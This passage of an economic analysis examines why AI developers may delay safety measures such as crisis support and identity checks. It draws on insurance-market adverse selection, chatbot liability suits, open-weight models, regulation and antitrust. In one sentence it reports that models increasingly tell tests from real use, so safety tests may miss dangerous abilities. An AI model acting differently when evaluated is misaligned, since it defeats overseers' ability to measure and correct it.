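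| | Health insurer | Employer | Lender | AI developer | Likely effect on timing in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a risky customer or worker | Insurer | Employer | Lender | Often outsiders | Exclusionary measures come later; protective ones depend on liability |
| What the seller sees | Claims, after treatment | Work, after hiring | Credit history, then repayments | Conversations as they happen | Earlier, unless knowledge creates liability |
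| Switching | Usually one plan, changed once a year | Usually one main job | Several lenders | Several models at once, some of them free to download | Rivals have less reason to follow an exclusionary measure |
| Speed | Yearly prices and enrolment | Months or years | Months or years | New models every few months | Measures that delay a release come later |
| What a bad case teaches | How to predict costs | Whom to hire | Whom to trust | How to build better safeguards | Earlier, unless rivals can copy the lesson |
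| Largest single loss | A very expensive patient | A very bad hire | An unpaid loan | Possibly a catastrophe | Late, then sudden |

### Who pays for the harm

An insurer that attracts sick members pays their medical bills, but much of the harm that risky AI users do falls on outsiders rather than the developer. Courts and regulators can change this by making developers pay damages, so whether risky users are costly enough to developers to cause adverse selection depends partly on the law.

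In the identity-check example, the checks cost $1,425 a year and remove 50 risky users, so they would save money once each of those users carried more than $28.50 a year in expected liability. A 1 in 100,000 chance per user each year of a $3 million judgment would be enough. A rival that had also taken in the other developer's 50 risky users would adopt the checks once expected liability passed $14.25 per risky user.

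Liability can encourage or discourage protective measures, because it gives a developer a reason to protect distressed users but also a new reason not to attract them. In one version of the crisis-support example, distressed users cost a developer nothing unless it offers support. If courts start awarding damages in that version, the first adopter's total liability falls only if support cuts the expected liability per risky user by more than 44%, because the adopter has 90 of these users instead of 50. If support cuts liability per user by 60%, going first pays once the expected liability for an unsupported user exceeds about $57 a year. If it cuts liability per user by only 30%, heavier liability makes going first even less attractive.

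The legal standard also affects whether going first is profitable. If courts excused any developer that took reasonable care, and counted crisis support as reasonable care, going first would be profitable at anything above $16.

American courts have not yet settled who pays for harm linked to chatbots. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself, allegedly with a chatbot's encouragement. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. A settlement costs a company money but sets no legal precedent. Similar cases against OpenAI were continuing at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

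One lawsuit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). How courts treat this defence affects how much adverse selection costs a developer. Attracting at-risk users will cost less if courts accept that a company owes less when a user was already at risk, and more if they decide that a company should take more care with vulnerable people.

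The cases most relevant to malicious users arise from a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Survivors and victims' families allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that after the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss them. If OpenAI wins, most malicious users will remain, financially, ordinary paying customers.

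One user can also lead to more than one claim. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. His estate is suing in federal court, and his mother's estate is suing in a California court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit as a duplicate, because the harm to him and the harm to his mother raise different questions.

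Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. Such suits make it legally riskier to advertise a safety measure that later fails. A developer might therefore adopt crisis support but say little about it, which would also attract fewer distressed users from rivals. Some Massachusetts health plans similarly kept quiet about their mental health benefits.

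Some liability has nothing to do with users. California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face concerns experimental models that OpenAI was testing itself. The Lithuanian report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (tv3.lt) says the state accuses OpenAI of inadequate safety procedures and of knowingly testing a dangerous product without supervision. A win for California would strengthen the case for internal safety measures but would not change how much any group of users costs the developer.

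OpenAI may also lose a defence that social media companies have relied on. Section 230, an American law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, but Stan (2026) says in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots.

Even if plaintiffs start to win, lawsuits will affect developers' decisions slowly. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026) describes two jury verdicts from March 2026, one against Meta and Google and one against Meta alone, over harm to young people on social media. It concludes that litigation can expose new harms but moves more slowly than young people take up new technology. A recent case against OpenAI illustrates the delay. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports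 that a woman with epilepsy died in February 2026 after GPT-4o had allegedly given her a schedule for stopping her medicine. OpenAI removed the model from the consumer version of ChatGPT within days of her death, but her parents did not sue until October.

### What a developer can see

A health insurer usually learns that a member is ill when the bills arrive. A chatbot company can detect signs of a crisis during the conversation and respond to that user alone, by changing the model's answers, alerting staff or restricting the account. It can therefore offer costly support to the few people who seem to need it, without redesigning the product for everyone. It can also try a measure on a small group first. Both options should lead companies to adopt safety measures earlier.

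However, observing which users are costly does not remove adverse selection if the company cannot charge them more. It does let the company discourage those users discreetly, for instance by giving them less helpful service.

A developer that can detect danger may also have a duty to act on it. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself in April 2026, accuses OpenAI of failing to intervene although it could flag dangerous conversations or restrict users, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's systems did detect how serious their son's conversations were, according to Fortune (2025). British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not reporting violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting.

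OpenAI has argued in one of the Florida cases that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company whose own system has flagged the user would find that argument harder to make. A developer might therefore put off better detection, because each alert it fails to act on could become evidence against it. But weak detection may also expose it to liability. One widow alleges in her suit that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or "was never properly designed to recognize the threat", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. If courts accept both grounds for liability, developers will have little to gain by delaying better detection.

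Privacy law limits what developers can collect. The eight states accuse OpenAI both of gathering children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. A company could address the second complaint by checking every user's identity, but would then hold more personal data. A developer that restricts a risky account also does not know whether the same person has opened another.

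### Models that never adopt

Chatbot users can easily have several apps and take each request to whichever suits it, whereas employees seldom have two full-time jobs and few people have two health plans. This makes all kinds of selection harder to predict. Someone in distress might use one company's crisis support at night and another company's chatbot for everything else, leaving the first company to pay for the support while the second gets most of their business.

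Some competing AI models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Once people have copies, the developer cannot add identity checks or a crisis team to them, and later laws are hard to enforce against them. Each open-weight model is in effect a competitor that never adopts safety measures. The insurance, employment and lending markets have no close equivalent. A bank that lends to everyone, for example, can fail or be closed.

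In the earlier example of twenty developers whose independent checks each stop 90% of malicious users, 88% of those who try every developer get past at least one of them. If a capable open-weight model is available, everyone willing and able to run it gets what they want, however good the other developers' checks are, and a shared list of banned accounts would not stop them.

When a safety measure pushes risky users to models they run on their own computers, rivals have less reason to adopt the measure too, because no other company bears the losses from those users.

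But excluding malicious users is still useful while open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, because it can keep a dangerous new ability from those users until an open-weight model has it too. Most of the benefit would come in the first months after a release, so a developer that waited for its rivals to adopt the measure could miss that period.

The lack of safety measures in open-weight models matters less when the measures are protective, such as crisis support. A person in crisis is unlikely to download a model because it lacks crisis support. The people most likely to be harmed by its absence are users of small apps that other companies build on open-weight models. These companies could offer support themselves, though many may be unable to afford the staff.

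### Speed, learning and rare disasters

Harvard's generous health plan took three years to fail, and the Medicare plans with extra cover declined over about four years. AI companies may release several models in that time. For a developer in a close race, losing customers during a delay may matter more than who its customers are. In the crisis-support example, adverse selection leaves the first adopter $1,800 a year worse off. If an ordinary user is worth $20 a year, losing a tenth of its 950 ordinary users to a faster rival would cost the developer $1,900 a year.

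The comparison applies only to measures that delay a release. Longer testing may delay one, but a company can usually add crisis support or identity checks to a chatbot already on the market. Speed therefore better explains why companies put off internal measures than why they put off measures that sort users.

A developer can also learn from risky users in a way that a lender cannot learn from bad borrowers. Each conversation with a person in crisis can show where the chatbot's answers fail, and each attempted fraud can help train a filter. In the original crisis-support example, the lone adopter would break even if it learned something worth $20 from each of its 90 risky users. This is a reason to adopt safeguards first, but it would be a weak one if rivals could quickly copy the improved versions. Privacy rules may also prevent the developer from using the most revealing conversations.

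Rare disasters make a developer's own experience misleading. Suppose one distressed user in 100,000 leads to a $10 million loss each year, an average of $100 per distressed user. The chatbot company from the first section, with 15,000 distressed users, would expect such a loss about once every seven years. If its new crisis support attracted another 12,000 but did not reduce the risk per user, it would expect one about every four years. Yet the chance of a year without a disaster would fall only from 86% to 76%.

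Health insurers can average their costs over thousands of claims and notice a change in their members within a year or two. An AI company may notice nothing until a disaster happens, then blame the disaster on a safety measure that was working or rush to adopt one that would not have helped. Developers that judge by average past costs will probably adopt safety measures too late. For harms such as biological attacks, learning the average from experience would mean letting too many people die first.

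### Duties that start on the same day

A law that binds every developer from the same day removes the disadvantage of adopting first among the companies it covers. In the original crisis-support example, each developer gains $800 if both adopt but $1,000 if it holds out while its rival adopts. A fine of just over $200 a year would therefore make holding out less profitable than adopting. If regulators caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $2,000.

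Most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in early 2026, but Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

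New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents promptly. It does not cover small companies, including most of those behind the companion apps that recruited Character.AI's teenage users. Another weakness is that neither rivals nor the public can see whether a developer follows its published framework, which an audit requirement such as the one in Illinois addresses. If audits are reliable, a developer can spend more time on testing with less fear that its rivals are only pretending to do the same.

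All of these laws mainly cover internal measures. They may reduce the commercial penalty for being careful, but they do little about adverse selection because they don't require crisis support or identity checks. California's law on companion chatbots comes closer to addressing it. Since January 2026, the law has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, so no operator had to go first. But a referral is much cheaper than a trained member of staff, and a company that offers more than the law requires may still attract more than its share of people in distress. Medicare's standard drug benefit left the same problem for insurers that offered more than the required coverage.

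In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such an accord can work if each company wants to adopt a measure as long as the others do, because it sets a date for adoption and gives the companies some confidence in one another. This is true in the version of the crisis-support example where "all adopt" and "none adopts" are both stable. In the original version, each company would gain $200 by breaking its word, and a voluntary accord has no fine to deter it. The accord also covers internal measures, which are the hardest for the other signatories to check.

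### Counterparts to risk adjustment

Risk adjustment would deal with adverse selection more directly, without requiring every company to offer the same product. Suppose the developer with fewer risky users in the original crisis-support example had to pay the one with more. If one developer adopts alone, it has 90 risky users and its rival has 10, so each is 40 away from the average of 50. A payment of $45 for each of those 40 users would transfer $1,800 to the first adopter and cover its whole loss. The rival would then lose $800 by holding out, but gain $800 by adopting too. With any payment above $45 per user, each developer would do better by adopting, whether or not the other did.

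Cases are harder to verify for chatbot companies than for health insurers. An insurer can point to a diagnosis, but a chatbot company would be claiming money based on its own detector. About 1,000 of the 2,350 people flagged in the earlier example are false alarms, and a company paid by the case would have little reason to remove them. A fund could pay only for cases that trained staff had handled and an auditor had checked. The money would then support the work of handling cases, though a company might still drag out easy ones.

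Pooled funding avoids some of the adverse selection. Every developer could pay a small charge per user towards an independent crisis service and refer people to it, so a company that attracted more distressed users would not have to pay for them alone. The service would resemble the helplines that ChatGPT already points to, but the companies would pay for the extra demand they create. If it were separate from the chatbots, however, it could not prevent a harmful answer before the referral.

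Developers could also share incident data. This would help with rare disasters, because twenty companies together would see far more cases than one, although it would not compensate anyone. It would also give developers that had not adopted a measure better evidence of whether it worked, so they would have less reason to wait and watch.

In the United States, antitrust law probably allows much of this exchange of information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies that companies can generally share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, AI developers should be able to share model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. The statement distinguishes such information from facts about prices, output, customers and costs. A private fund would need some of those facts to compare how many distressed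 users each company had and how much those users cost it. A government agency, or an independent body that kept each company's figures secret, could make that comparison with less antitrust risk.

A joint list of banned users looks even riskier, since competitors would in effect be agreeing on whom to refuse. Mondaq advises companies to assess whether a collaboration could exclude others, to keep it narrow and to keep making their own decisions. Developers would follow that advice more closely if they shared the technical signs of a particular attack and each decided for itself what to do about the account.

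Agreements on timing are the most legally sensitive. Four subscribers have brought a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence includes a statement by senior employees of several AI companies about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs thus accept only unilateral slowdowns, which companies have the most reason to avoid according to the race models. In November a judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports.

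An agreement to introduce crisis support on the same day would be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because customers would get more rather than less. Companies would still have to set their own prices for it. The agreement might also need to let any of them introduce it sooner, which would not harm users.

Safety alone may not justify an agreement that restricts competition. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust experts, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one contributor cites *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected that defence. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes only a handful of the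 experts.

The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. The Justice Department has been more welcoming and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Guidance from either agency could reassure companies but would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

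Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report from September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption covers catastrophic threats and would not help companies that wanted to share the cost of looking after users in distress.

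### The case against mandates

The most serious objection to requiring a safety measure is that legislators may choose the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early rules can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test that was informative when a law passed may soon miss dangerous abilities. A company required to run that test may spend less on finding a better one.

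A uniform duty is more dangerous for protective measures than it may appear, because nobody yet knows which kind of crisis support works best. If one developer tries staffed support, another alerts relatives and a third improves the model's answers, all of them can learn from the results. Requiring the same feature from every developer would end adverse selection over that feature, but it would also end much of the experimentation. A law could instead require a result, such as a maximum rate of bad answers in an independent test, and let developers choose the method. This could preserve more of the experimentation, but also more of the adverse selection, and it would require a test that companies could not easily game.

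Theoretical models lead to conflicting conclusions about how strict a safety standard should be. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard leads companies to invest more in safety, but a strict one reduces their profits and may slow AI adoption or drive the supplier of the language model out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with a model by Laufer and colleagues in which weak regulation can leave companies investing less in safety than before. The models make different assumptions about what safety costs and how companies compete, and neither includes users who sort themselves by risk.

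Mandates can also protect large companies from small ones. Ferguson compares regulation combined with an antitrust exemption to digging a moat. In the crisis-support example, a developer with 1,000 users gains $800 if everyone must adopt. A developer with 100 users and the same share of risky ones loses $820, because it earns an extra $380 from its ordinary users but spends an extra $200 on its risky ones and pays the same fixed cost of $1,000. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear joint safety standards for a similar reason.

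An exemption for small developers would solve that problem but leave risky users somewhere else to go. How much this matters depends on the measure. Suppose two developers with 1,000 users each must offer crisis support and a third, with 100 users, is exempt. If four of the small developer's five risky users move to the large ones, each large developer gains two risky users, which costs it $130 but still leaves it $670 better off. If the law requires identity checks instead, the small developer could receive all 100 risky users that the large ones turn away, which would double its number of users.

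Lawmakers could therefore exempt small companies from a duty to provide costly crisis support without recreating much of the first adopter's problem. Exemptions from duties to exclude certain users are more dangerous, and so are gaps between countries' rules. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state-owned newspaper China Daily, which objected that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". China Daily has an interest in saying so, but American identity checks would do little to stop a malicious user who could get the same help from a Chinese model.
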